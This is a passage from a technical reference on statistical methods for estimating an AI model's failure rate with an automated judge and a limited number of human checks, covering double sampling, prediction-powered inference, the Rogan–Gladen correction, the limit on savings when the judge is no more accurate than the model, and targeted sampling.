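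The qualification "large-sample" matters when failures are uncommon. A random sample of 383 outputs from the running case would contain only about four failures that the judge missed, on average, and there is a 2% chance that it would contain none. In that case, the estimate would not account for missed failures, and the usual interval would be too narrow. Chen, Lu and colleagues calculate their intervals on a log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0% and 100% but can't make up for a sample with too few missed failures.

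### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The main alternative comes from medical screening, where epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It starts from the formula for the expected raw score, θs + (1 − θ)f, and solves it for θ. Shen and colleagues give the version for a failure rate:

θ = (raw score − f) / (s − f)

In the running case, this is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10%. People's checks provide the estimates of s and f.

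Errors in those estimates carry over into the result. If people check n₁ failures and n₀ good outputs, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is, for a failure rate,

[q(1 − q)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

The main problem is the division by (s − f)², which makes the variance 1.4 times as large for the judge in the running example and 25 times as large for a judge that flags 60% of failures and 40% of good outputs. The corrected failure rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time has an expected raw score of 5.85%, so if the human checks happen to put the false-alarm rate at 6.5%, the corrected failure rate is −0.8%. Lee and colleagues cut off intervals at 0% and 100%.

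When people check a random sample and the number of judged outputs is unlimited, the variance simplifies, and the correction needs n*(1 − K)/K checks. That is 1/K times as many as double sampling. For a judge with a K of 0.9, the difference is only 11%, but at 0.2 the correction needs five times as many. In the running case, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Checks with unlimited judged outputs | Checks with 10,000 unchecked judged outputs |
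|---|---|---|
| People alone | 864 | 864 |
| Double sampling or tuned PPI | 383 | 402 |
| Plain PPI | 516 | 582 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 688 | 814 |

The correction does worse than people alone whenever K is below one half. Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition for it to help and tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' responses. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it.

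The number of checks needed also depends on how people divide them between failures and good outputs. With an even split, the running case would need about 1,050 checks, more than without a judge. Because 90% of outputs are good, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, and an even split uses too many checks on failures. Lee and colleagues' algorithm uses a small pilot to find a better split, but here even the best split saves only about eight checks over a random sample.

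Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair of models) to correct two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

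But these judges were so weak that none of the methods saved human work. The standard formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from 41 to 49 human votes alone. The experiment provides good evidence about which method works best with a poor judge, but little about how much human work a good judge would save.

### Using checks from another model

So far, people have checked a random sample of the same outputs that the judge scored. Developers often have an older set of human checks instead, perhaps from a previous version of the model, and would like to reuse it. Suppose the older version failed 20% of the time and the new one fails 10%, while the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay at 90% and 5%. With a very large number of outputs and checks, so that there is no sampling error, the methods give these estimates for the new version:

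| Method | Estimated failure rate (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|
| Old human checks alone | 20% |
| Judge's raw score | 13.5% |
| Double sampling or tuned PPI | 13.3% |
| Plain PPI | 11.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% |

Double sampling does badly because it relies on the share of flags that are right, which fell from 82% for the old version to 67% for the new one because there are fewer real failures to flag. Rogan–Gladen relies on the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which don't have to change when failures become rarer. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen. They simulated a model that was right half the time and varied its accuracy in the human-checked set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI and an estimator equivalent to double sampling did not.

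Their result depends on the judge catching the new model's failures at the same rate as the old model's, which it often doesn't. The model with subtler failures described earlier fails 12% of the time but has a raw score of 11.6%, because the judge catches only 60% of its failures. With the old catch rate of 90%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of its failure rate is 7.8%, so it still looks better than the running model.

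Fiedler found a more extreme case in real data, using biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But with one shared set of human checks, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind using one judge and 22 points behind using another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The first judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The gap between the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

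Giving each model its own human checks removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for the first judge then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned PPI, which also used separate checks, ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 14 to 15 points.

Sharing a correction between models can be unsafe even when a test finds no significant difference in the judge's error rates. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in either judge's performance on the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

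Analysts can't avoid this problem by using a different formula to share checks between models. Fiedler shows that if PPI uses checks from one model to estimate another's accuracy, the only weight that removes the bias is 1/(s − f), which makes PPI the same as Rogan–Gladen. PPI then multiplies any small difference in the judge's error rates between the two models by the same factor.

### Comparing two models with a judge

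A judge also reduces the number of checks needed to compare two models. Chen, Guo and Li show that when people check both models on the same prompts, the saving depends on how well the difference between the judge's two verdicts predicts the difference between the two human verdicts. The squared correlation between these differences can be much lower or much higher than either model's K.

Without a judge, the earlier comparison between failure rates of 10% and 8% needs about 3,530 human checks on shared prompts or 6,420 on separate ones. Suppose the judge from the running example scores an unlimited number of outputs from each model, and its errors on the two models' answers are independent. On shared prompts, the squared correlation for the differences is then about 0.39, so the comparison needs about 2,160 human checks. On separate prompts, K is 0.56 for one model and 0.51 for the other,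 so it needs about 2,980.

Sharing prompts therefore saves 27% of the checks when the judge is used, compared with 45% without it. Swensen found the same pattern in constructed examples about employment, where interviewing some of the same people twice helped less when the registers were more accurate. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on both models' answers to a prompt, those mistakes partly cancel out, and shared prompts save more.

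### Choosing a method

If people can check a random sample of the outputs being judged, the best methods for estimating a failure rate are double sampling and tuned PPI. Both are more precise than the alternatives in large samples, and neither requires the judge's error rates to stay the same from one model to the next. There is little reason to use plain PPI when software can do the tuning. If K is very low, say below 0.1, the judge saves less than a tenth of the checks and may not be worth setting up.

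Rogan–Gladen is for cases where new checks are impossible or too slow, and it needs a judge whose catch rate is far above its false-alarm rate. A developer that releases a version every month, each with a failure rate near 10%, needs about 4,600 checks a year to measure every version to within two points by double sampling. With Rogan–Gladen, the developer could use the same 688 checks for all twelve versions, and the margin would still be about two points for a version that failed only 5% of the time. But any error in the estimated catch rate or false-alarm rate would affect all twelve results.

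Fiedler points out that developers can't keep all of this saving, because they need some human checks on each model to find out whether sharing is justified. If they draw the new checks at random, they can also use them for double sampling and see whether the two estimates agree. For the model with subtler failures, double sampling gives 12% on average and Rogan–Gladen with the old checks gives 7.8%. With 100 new checks, this difference would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time. With 400, that would rise to about 70%, but 400 is more than double sampling needs to measure the running model to within two points.

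## The limit when the judge is no more accurate than the model

In the running case, a judge cuts the human checks needed for a two-point margin from 864 to 383, a reduction of more than half. It can do this because it is wrong about only 5.5% of outputs, while the model fails on 10%. If the judge made mistakes at least as often as the model failed, it couldn't cut the checks by more than half, however many outputs it scored. Dorner and colleagues proved this limit in their paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The limit matters most for the newest models, because the only judges available for the best model may be worse than it is.

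### What the theorem says

Dorner and colleagues count successes where this reference counts failures, and their q is the catch rate, not the share of outputs that the judge flags. Their symbols translate as follows:

| Their symbol | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| b | Share of the model's outputs that are good | 1 − θ |
| p | Share of good outputs that the judge passes | 1 − f |
| q | Share of failures that the judge flags | s |
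| AG | Agreement between judge and people | 1 − the judge's error rate |
| ρ² | Squared correlation between the two verdicts | K |
| τ | Saving factor: checks needed without the judge, divided by checks needed with it | At most 1/(1 − K) |

The theorem assumes that the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model succeeds. The second condition is the important one. In terms of errors, it is

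θ(1 − s) + (1 − θ)f ≥ θ

The judge is no more accurate than the model when its error rate, counting both misses and false alarms, is at least as high as the model's failure rate. In that case, K is at most one half and the saving factor is at most two.

A better formula can't remove the limit, because Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass/fail verdicts and a random sample of checks, no unbiased method is more precise than tuned PPI. The proof also covers judges that aren't language models. If developers use crowdworkers as a cheap substitute for experts, and the crowd's majority vote is wrong more often than the model, using the crowd can't save more than half of the expert checks.

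### Why the limit is one half

For any judge that flags failures more often than good outputs, the limit follows from a short argument. Subtracting the misses, θ(1 − s), from both sides of the condition leaves

(1 − θ)f ≥ θs

The left side is now the share of outputs that the judge wrongly flags, and the right side is the share that it correctly flags as failures. A judge that errs as often as the model fails therefore raises at least one false alarm for every failure it catches, so at most half of the outputs it flags are real failures.

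The formula for K can also be written as a product:

K = (s − f) × (failure rate among flagged outputs − failure rate among passed outputs)

The first factor can't exceed 1. The second can't exceed the failure rate among flagged outputs, which is at most one half. So K is at most one half. The full proof also covers judges that flag good outputs more often than failures.

Suppose the model in the running case improves until it fails on 5% of outputs, while the judge keeps its catch rate of 90% and its false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 fail. The judge catches 450 of them, misses 50 and wrongly flags 475 good outputs, so it makes 525 mistakes to the model's 500. Of the 925 outputs it flags, 48.6% are failures, compared with 0.6% of those it passes. K is 0.85 × 0.48, or about 0.41. A two-point margin would take 456 checks without the judge and about 270 with it, or 41% fewer.

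K gets close to one half only if the judge catches nearly every failure and failures are rare. According to a formula in the proof, the largest possible saving factor is 2(1 − θ), where θ is the model's failure rate. That is 1.98 for a model that fails 1% of the time, 1.8 at 10%, and 1.4 at 30%.

The limit is far lower if the model gets right every question that the judge gets right. Suppose the judge grades yes/no questions by answering them itself. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and because there is only one wrong answer, the judge agrees with the model's answer and passes it. The judge therefore catches no failures, and all its flags are false alarms. Dorner and colleagues show that K is then at most one ninth, which would save 11% of the checks. Saving that much requires a judge that is right only half the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, K is at most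 0.3%.

Such a judge also ranks models backwards. Each extra question that a better model gets right is another disagreement with the judge, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this by taking Claude's answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU and correcting some of the wrong ones to create fictitious better models. They then graded the models using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but this grading reversed the models' true order.

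### Judges that make fewer mistakes than the model

The limit loosens gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is between 0 and 1, the saving factor is at most 2/ε. The judge in the running case makes 55 mistakes for every 100 the model makes, so ε is 0.55 and the limit is 3.6. The judge's actual saving factor is 2.3.

The limit comes from the uncertainty that remains after the judge's verdict. If that verdict has a chance v of being wrong, the variance of the human verdict is still v(1 − v), which is at least v/2 when v is at most one half. Averaged over all outputs, the remaining variance is therefore at least half the judge's error rate, or εθ/2. Without a judge, the variance is θ(1 − θ). Dividing this by the remaining variance gives a saving factor of at most 2(1 − θ)/ε, which is slightly stricter than 2/ε. If most of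 the judge's flags are wrong, v is above one half for flagged outputs and this argument fails, but K is then below one half anyway.

Very accurate judges don't get near this limit, because v(1 − v) is close to v when v is small. Suppose the model fails on 10% of outputs and the judge misjudges 1%. The stricter limit is 18, but the actual saving factor is between 9.1 and 9.9, depending on the mix of misses and false alarms. People would need to check 87 to 95 outputs instead of 864. As a rule of thumb, the saving factor for such judges is about 1/ε.

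The same limits apply to judges that report a probability instead of a pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues first adjust these probabilities so that, for example, outputs given a 70% chance of being good are good 70% of the time. They then calculate the judge's error rate from the adjusted probabilities. Their proof for probabilities covers only PPI, so another unbiased method might do better.

### High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving

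A judge with a high agreement rate can still save no human checks. Dorner and colleagues show that for any agreement rate from 50% up to just under 100%, some judges have a K of exactly zero, even when the raw score is right on average.

For example, suppose a model fails on 2.83% of its outputs, and a judge flags 2.83% of them at random without reading any. This judge agrees with people 94.5% of the time, the same as the judge in the running case. Its expected raw score equals the true failure rate, but its verdict on an output is unrelated to whether that output failed. The analyst doesn't know in advance that the raw score is right, and confirming it would take as many human checks as measuring the failure rate directly.

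The difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate is a better guide, because it limits K on both sides:

4θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² ≤ K ≤ s − f

In the running case, K is 0.56, between its limits of 0.26 and 0.85. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, K was much closer to its lower limit. The upper limit can be used to rule out judges before anyone plans an audit. For example, the judges of student programs described earlier recognised fewer than 25% of invalid outputs, so they could save less than a quarter of the checks on such outputs.

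### The experiments

Dorner and colleagues tested how large the saving could be with models that were leading or recent in 2024. They measured K for each pair of judge and model and calculated the saving factor K would allow if the judge scored an unlimited number of outputs.

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues replaced the official answers with the judge's own and marked a model correct if it gave the same answer as the judge. They did the same on TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark. In a second version of the MMLU test, the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the probability that the model's answer was right. On MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions, GPT-4 chose the better of two responses. The researchers compared its choices with the majority vote of human experts, leaving out ties.

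| Test | Judges | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, pass/fail | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | Below 2, except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B |
| MMLU, probabilities | Llama 3.1 405B | Below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro; slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B; above 2 for Llama 2 7B |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Below 2 for all six chatbots, but close to 2 for some |
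| TruthfulQA | The three leading models on a public leaderboard | Below 2, even when the strongest model graded the weakest |

The exceptions fit the theory, since Llama 2 7B was much weaker than the models judging it. More surprisingly, the factor usually stayed below two even when the judge was somewhat better than the model, as when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using probabilities helped in every case, but the factor exceeded two only for the weaker models.

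In the MMLU design, the judge has to solve each problem itself and gets no benefit from seeing an answer, so judging is exactly as hard as answering. The results are good evidence about judges that work this way, but weaker evidence about judges that check a model's reasoning for mistakes or run its code. MT-Bench is closer to this second kind of judging, because GPT-4 compared two finished responses, but it covered only one judge and six chatbots that are now several generations old.

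### Later evidence

The theorem still holds, but the measured values of K go out of date, so developers can't use the 2024 results to determine how many human checks a current judge would save on a current model.

Later work on machine translation, where researchers have compared automatic scores with human ones for decades, found small savings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) estimates how many human ratings different automatic metrics would save when comparing two translation systems. The best metric would save about 9% for Chinese-to-English translations from 2022 and about 19% for English-to-Chinese translations from 2023. GEMBA-MQM, which uses a language model, would save 9% on the English-to-Chinese translations. To check that the squared correlation predicts real savings, Gao and colleagues also counted the ratings needed in repeated samples.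 On each of six datasets, predicted and actual savings correlated across the metrics at 0.86 to 0.99.

These figures don't test the limit directly, because they are for differences between systems and most of the metrics are specialised models. They do show that a judge can fall far short of a factor of two. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared LLM judges with workers' ratings on occupational tasks, found even smaller savings. K was at most 0.085, so the judges could save no more than 8.5% of the ratings. In practice they gave no consistent gain, and the confidence intervals were wider than with human ratings alone at every sample size tested. The judges had to predict what workers would think of an output, and skill at the task itself may not help much with that.

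### When answers are easier to check than to find

Developers can avoid more than half of the human checks if judging is substantially easier than the task. For example, multiplying the factors of a large number to check them is much easier than finding them. A judge of code can run tests the model never saw, and a judge of exam answers can consult the official solution. Dorner and colleagues name this as the main exception to their result, along with tasks that have plenty of data for training a specialised judge. In either case, a judge can make fewer mistakes than the model even if it is less capable overall.

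But a judge has to be accurate relative to the failure rate, and that is much harder when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on one output in 1,000, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Checking is clearly easier than doing here, in the sense that the judge never misses a failure. Yet only about 9% of its flags are correct, and K is 0.09. Saving half of the checks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and saving 90% would require about 0.01%:

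| False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right | Checks saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 91% |

For severe failures, then, a judge must both recognise bad outputs and pass thousands of good ones in a row without raising a false alarm.

Using a newer and larger model as the judge also doesn't guarantee that judging will be easier. On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 4 31B judged answers from the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B. The difference between its catch rate and its false-alarm rate was only 0.18, so K was at most 0.18. On mathematics questions the difference was 0.64, which could allow a much larger reduction in human checks. A developer can't tell which case applies without some human checks.

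### Other ways past the limit

The theorem assumes that people check outputs at random. If they check more of the outputs on which the judge is unreliable, they can do better than the limit, and the saving depends on how well they can identify those outputs in advance. Dorner and colleagues looked for such an advantage by splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the saving factor stayed below two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in six subjects for Claude and one for Llama. But subject is a fairly crude way to divide outputs, and dividing them by the judge's verdict or confidence could separate reliable judgments from unreliable ones much better.

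Knowledge from earlier audits can reduce the number of human checks far more. The theorem assumes that the analyst has to learn the judge's error rates from the current checks. If the analyst already knew the catch rate and the false-alarm rate exactly, the Rogan–Gladen correction would need no new human checks. For the model that fails 5% of the time, about 1,120 judge verdicts would then give a margin of two points.

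The old error rates may no longer apply. If the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 7% without anyone noticing, the corrected failure rate would be 7.2% instead of 5%, an error larger than the two-point margin. Fiedler simulated comparisons in which the judge worked better on one model than on the other. When the catch rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, using the same correction for both models produced more bias than using the raw scores.

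Analysts can also accept a biased estimate, one that is slightly wrong on average, because it can still be closer to the truth most of the time if it varies less from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, but restrict each error rate to a plausible range. By default, they calculate this range from the human checks, as an interval with a 75% probability of containing the true value. The range could also come from outside information about the judge.

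In tests on simulated and real data, this reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike, roughly equivalent to 10% more human checks. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to about 43% more checks. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

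These gains are useful but much smaller than a factor of two, and they come with a risk. If each range has a 75% chance of containing the true rate, at least one of the two will miss it in roughly 44% of audits, usually by a small amount, and the estimate may then be biased. That may be acceptable for tracking a common failure from month to month, but it is harder to accept when certifying that a model fails less often than some limit, because a small bias in the model's favour could let a model over the limit pass.

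The limit also applies only to measuring one model's failure rate. Comparing two models on the same prompts can save many more human checks if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose one model fails on 5% of prompts and the other on 4%. The judge catches every failure, but it also wrongly flags both models on the same 6% of prompts, where both gave good answers. For each model separately, false alarms outnumber caught failures, so K is below one half. But when the analyst subtracts one model's verdicts from the other's, the false alarms cancel, leaving the true difference on every prompt. The squared correlation for the comparison is therefore 1, and the judge could replace almost all of the human checks. Real judges' mistakes won't match this neatly, so developers would need to have humans check both models' answers on a sample of prompts to find out how many checks they can save.

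## Choosing which outputs people should check

The running case needs 383 random checks for a two-point margin. About 331 of these fall on outputs that the judge passed, and people find only about four failures among them. Checking fewer passed outputs and more flagged ones lowers the total to about 234.

### Flagged and passed outputs as separate strata

Double sampling already estimates the failure rate separately for flagged and passed outputs. The auditor can also decide how many checks each group gets. Survey statisticians call groups sampled at their own rates strata. With an unlimited number of judged outputs, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

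W_F²σ_F²/n_F + W_P²σ_P²/n_P

F and P stand for flagged and passed. For each group, W is its share of all outputs, n is the number of outputs people check, and σ is the standard deviation of the human verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) when the group's outputs fail at rate p.

One more check in a group lowers that group's term by about W²σ²/n². If this is larger for flagged outputs than for passed ones, moving a check from the passed group to the flagged group makes the estimate more precise. The best split is the one where moving a check no longer helps, which happens when n is proportional to W × σ. This rule is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The total for a margin of w is then

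n = z²(W_Fσ_F + W_Pσ_P)² / w²

In the running case this gives:

| | Share of outputs | Failure rate | σ | Checks at random | Checks with Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13.5% | 66.7% | 0.47 | 52 | 95 |
| Passed | 86.5% | 1.2% | 0.11 | 331 | 139 |
| Total | | | | 383 | 234 |

If the judge has scored only 10,000 outputs, the total rises to 246.

The split doesn't have to be exact. Dividing the checks equally between the two groups requires 242 checks, only eight more than the best split. But a team that used 80% of its checks on flagged outputs would need 459, more than if it chose outputs at random.

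Neyman allocation can also reduce the number of checks by more than a factor of two, which is the limit only when outputs are checked at random. For the model that fails 5% of the time, it requires about 124 checks, compared with about 270 when outputs are chosen at random and 456 without a judge.

The saving depends on how much σ differs between the strata. Kim considers strata for different kinds of item, such as aspects of a conversation, which a judge may score more or less accurately. In one example, two strata have 500 items each, with K at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the study would need 200 human reviews without a judge. With the judge, the best split needs 94 reviews, 33 of them in the stratum where the judge is better. A split with 150 reviews in that stratum and 45 in the other is equally precise but needs 195 reviews.

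That comparison uses a bad split, though. By Kim's formula, checking the same share of both strata would take about 101 reviews. Across the cases Kim tried, stratifying saved at most 12.9% compared with a uniform rate, and barely 2% when K was 0.6 in one stratum and 0.3 in the other. The saving in the running case is 39%, because the judge's verdict separates uncertain outputs from fairly certain ones much better than these strata do.

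### Why people must still check passed outputs

Two-thirds of flagged outputs fail, compared with barely 1% of passed ones, but if people check only the flagged outputs, they can't tell how many outputs fail in total. They would know that at least 9% of all outputs fail, but the total is 10% if 1.2% of passed outputs fail and 13.3% if 5% of them do.

Even Neyman allocation leaves few checks for finding missed failures. The 139 passed outputs checked would contain 1.6 failures on average, with a 20% chance of containing none, compared with 2% for the larger random sample. If they contained none, up to 2.2% of all passed outputs could still be failures by the rule of three, which would add up to 1.9 points to the overall rate. Checking 250 passed outputs lowers the chance of finding no missed failures to about 5% and brings the total to 345 checks, still fewer than with random checks.

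This kind of targeting barely reduces the number of checks needed for rare and severe failures. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs passed by the judge contain a severe failure, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 passed outputs and find no severe failures. Checking flagged outputs can't reduce that number. The auditor could manage with fewer checks only if there were some further sign of which passed outputs are risky.

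### Active testing

A judge's score can provide such a sign, because it can divide outputs much more finely than a verdict of pass or fail. Active testing uses scores like this to give every output its own chance of selection. It has three parts:

1. A surrogate model predicts what the human verdict on each output would be. It can be the judge or a separate, cheaper model.
2. An acquisition function turns each prediction into a chance of selection, which is higher for outputs whose verdicts should tell the analyst more.
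3. After people have checked the selected outputs, the analyst reweights their verdicts to undo the uneven selection.

The usual reweighting method is the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth introduced in 2021. If people check n of N outputs, and π is the chance that the m-th output checked had of being selected at that draw, its verdict gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)π) − 1]

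The estimate is the average of weight times verdict, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Outputs that were more likely to be selected get lower weights. With random selection, π is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1.

Suppose there are four outputs, A to D, and people check two. On the first draw, the surrogate's predictions give A a 60% chance of selection, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. On the second draw, the remaining chances are scaled up to add to 100%. If the first draw is A, its weight is 0.61, and if it is D, its weight is 2. Exactly one output is a failure, so the true rate is 25%:

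| The only failure | Average estimate without weights | Average estimate with LURE | Standard deviation with LURE | Standard deviation with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 25% | 10 points | 25 points |
| D | 14% | 25% | 42 points | 25 points |

The weights remove the bias in both rows, whether or not the surrogate is right. But active testing is more precise than random checking only when the surrogate points to the right output. When the failure is D, 71% of samples don't include it and give an estimate of zero, and the rest give estimates between 67% and 150%.

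For pass/fail verdicts, the number of checks needed depends heavily on the acquisition function. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends selecting outputs in proportion to the root mean square of the predicted loss, which for a pass/fail verdict is the square root of the predicted chance of failure. In the running case, this would take about 301 checks with LURE. Selecting in proportion to the predicted chance of failure itself would take 864, exactly as many as random checking without a judge, because it leaves too few checks for passed outputs.

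That is still more than the 234 checks that Neyman allocation needs, partly because LURE uses the judge only to choose outputs and not in the estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add the judge's verdicts to the estimate, much as PPI does. They subtract from each human verdict λ times the difference between the judge's verdict on that output and its average verdict on all outputs. They then apply the LURE weights to the remainders, and select outputs according to the expected size of the remainder. In the running case, with λ at 0.66, this would take about 257 checks. In their experiments on tables of numerical data and on image classification, the method estimated errors more accurately than existing ones, but they didn't test it on generated text.

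### Tests on language models

Active testing used to be impractical for large language models because the surrogate had to be retrained as labels came in. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided retraining by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then leaving it unchanged. They evaluated versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on five tasks: classifying sentiment in film reviews, classifying sentiment in financial news, distinguishing subjective from objective sentences, detecting hate speech, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They used the datasets' existing labels in place of human checks.

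The estimate's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection. In the main comparison, which covered the four classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction was 32%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for evaluating a model ten times its size. On MMLU, the method still usually helped, but it had no advantage in the hardest setting.

These are reductions in squared error, not in the number of labels. A 32% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 18% smaller. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so an evaluator could reach the original error with roughly 32% fewer labels, but Berrada and colleagues didn't measure this directly. They also scored the models by the probability each gave the right label, a more graded measure than pass or fail.

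The method failed in one case, when Llama 2 70B was both the surrogate and the model under test on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues examined the reviews where the model gave the official label very little probability. Of the 45 most extreme, 75% had the wrong label, as did 67% of a wider group of 136. Removing all 136 reviews solved the problem.

A few bad labels can do so much damage because of how they are weighted. A confident surrogate gives an easy review a small chance of selection, so the review's label gets a large weight if it is selected. If that label is wrong, the model appears to have made a serious mistake, and the weight multiplies that apparent mistake. An auditor who targets human checks should therefore have a second person look at any failure found among outputs that were unlikely to be selected. The weaker 7B surrogate worked well on the same task.

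Berrada and colleagues also provide a way to notice such problems during an audit. The analyst repeatedly resamples the weighted results and measures how much the estimate changes. In their experiments, 95% intervals calculated this way for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time.

Active testing is harder with generated text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted LURE to models that write out full answers, and it did no better than random selection on any of four benchmarks. They first suspected the uncertainty measure, which averaged the surrogate's uncertainty about each next token. This average is high when the same answer can be phrased in many ways, even if the answer itself is certain. Language models also tend to be overconfident, which puts most of the scores in a narrow range.

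Liu and colleagues then tried semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. The surrogate answered each question ten times. If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy was zero. LURE still failed with this better measure, so they concluded that the weights caused the failure. Whenever the surrogate was confident about a question that was difficult for the tested model, the question was unlikely to be selected and had a very large weight.

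Their solution was to return to strata. They put all questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divided the rest into four equal groups by entropy. Every question in a stratum has the same chance of selection, so no single answer can get an extreme weight. They then used the surrogate's consistency to estimate σ in each stratum, and split the labels by approximate Neyman allocation. To match the precision of random selection, the method needed this many labels:

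| Benchmark | Models (surrogate → tested) | Random | Stratified | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B → 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B → 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano → GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B → 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average. In a separate comparison with the number of labels fixed at 70, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%, which makes the typical error up to about 15% smaller.

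Better allocation could not have improved these results much. On MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error was 83.7% of random selection's, and a perfect allocation across the same strata would have reduced it only to 82.8%. To save more, the strata would have to separate easy questions from hard ones more sharply. A program can also check the answers in all four benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues say that open-ended text remains difficult. The experiments don't show how much an auditor could save by stratifying on a judge's verdicts about the tested model's answers, because the strata came from how a smaller model answered the questions.

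### Balancing the cost of checks and verdicts

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined targeted selection with PPI. People label the items on which a model is uncertain, and the analyst relies on the model's predictions for the rest. The method gives valid confidence intervals whatever the quality of the model. For an output that nobody checks, the estimate uses the judge's score. For a checked output, it uses

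judge's score + (human verdict − judge's score) / π

where π is again the output's chance of selection. Dividing by π makes each checked output stand in for similar ones that nobody checked.

Zrnic and Candès take the number of human labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many to buy. Let c be the cost of a judge's verdict divided by the cost of a human check, and let MSE be the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human verdict. If every output has the same chance of a human check, the best rate is

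√[c × MSE / (θ(1 − θ) − MSE)]

If the judge is accurate enough to use, people should check a larger share of outputs when it is less accurate or its verdicts cost more. When MSE reaches θ(1 − θ)/(1 + c), the best rate is 1, so people should check everything without using the judge.

If a human check costs 500 times as much as a verdict, this threshold is 99.8% of θ(1 − θ), which is 0.0898 for the running model. When the judge gives only pass or fail, its MSE equals its error rate. That is 0.055 here, below the threshold, so the judge is worth using. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the threshold drops to about 0.0099. The same judge's error rate is then 0.0505, above the threshold, so the judge is not worth using under this rule.

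That second judge is still of some use. Its scores should be 15% for a flagged output and 0.1% for a passed one, the shares that really fail, instead of 100% and 0%. With these scores, MSE is (1 − K) times θ(1 − θ), and the formula becomes Tenenbein's rule for the human share. At a cost ratio of 500, the threshold then excludes only judges with a K below about 0.2%.

The best policy lets the rate vary between outputs. If u is the expected squared error of the judge's score on an output, the chance of a human check should be

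π = γ√u, where γ = √[c / (θ(1 − θ) − average u)]

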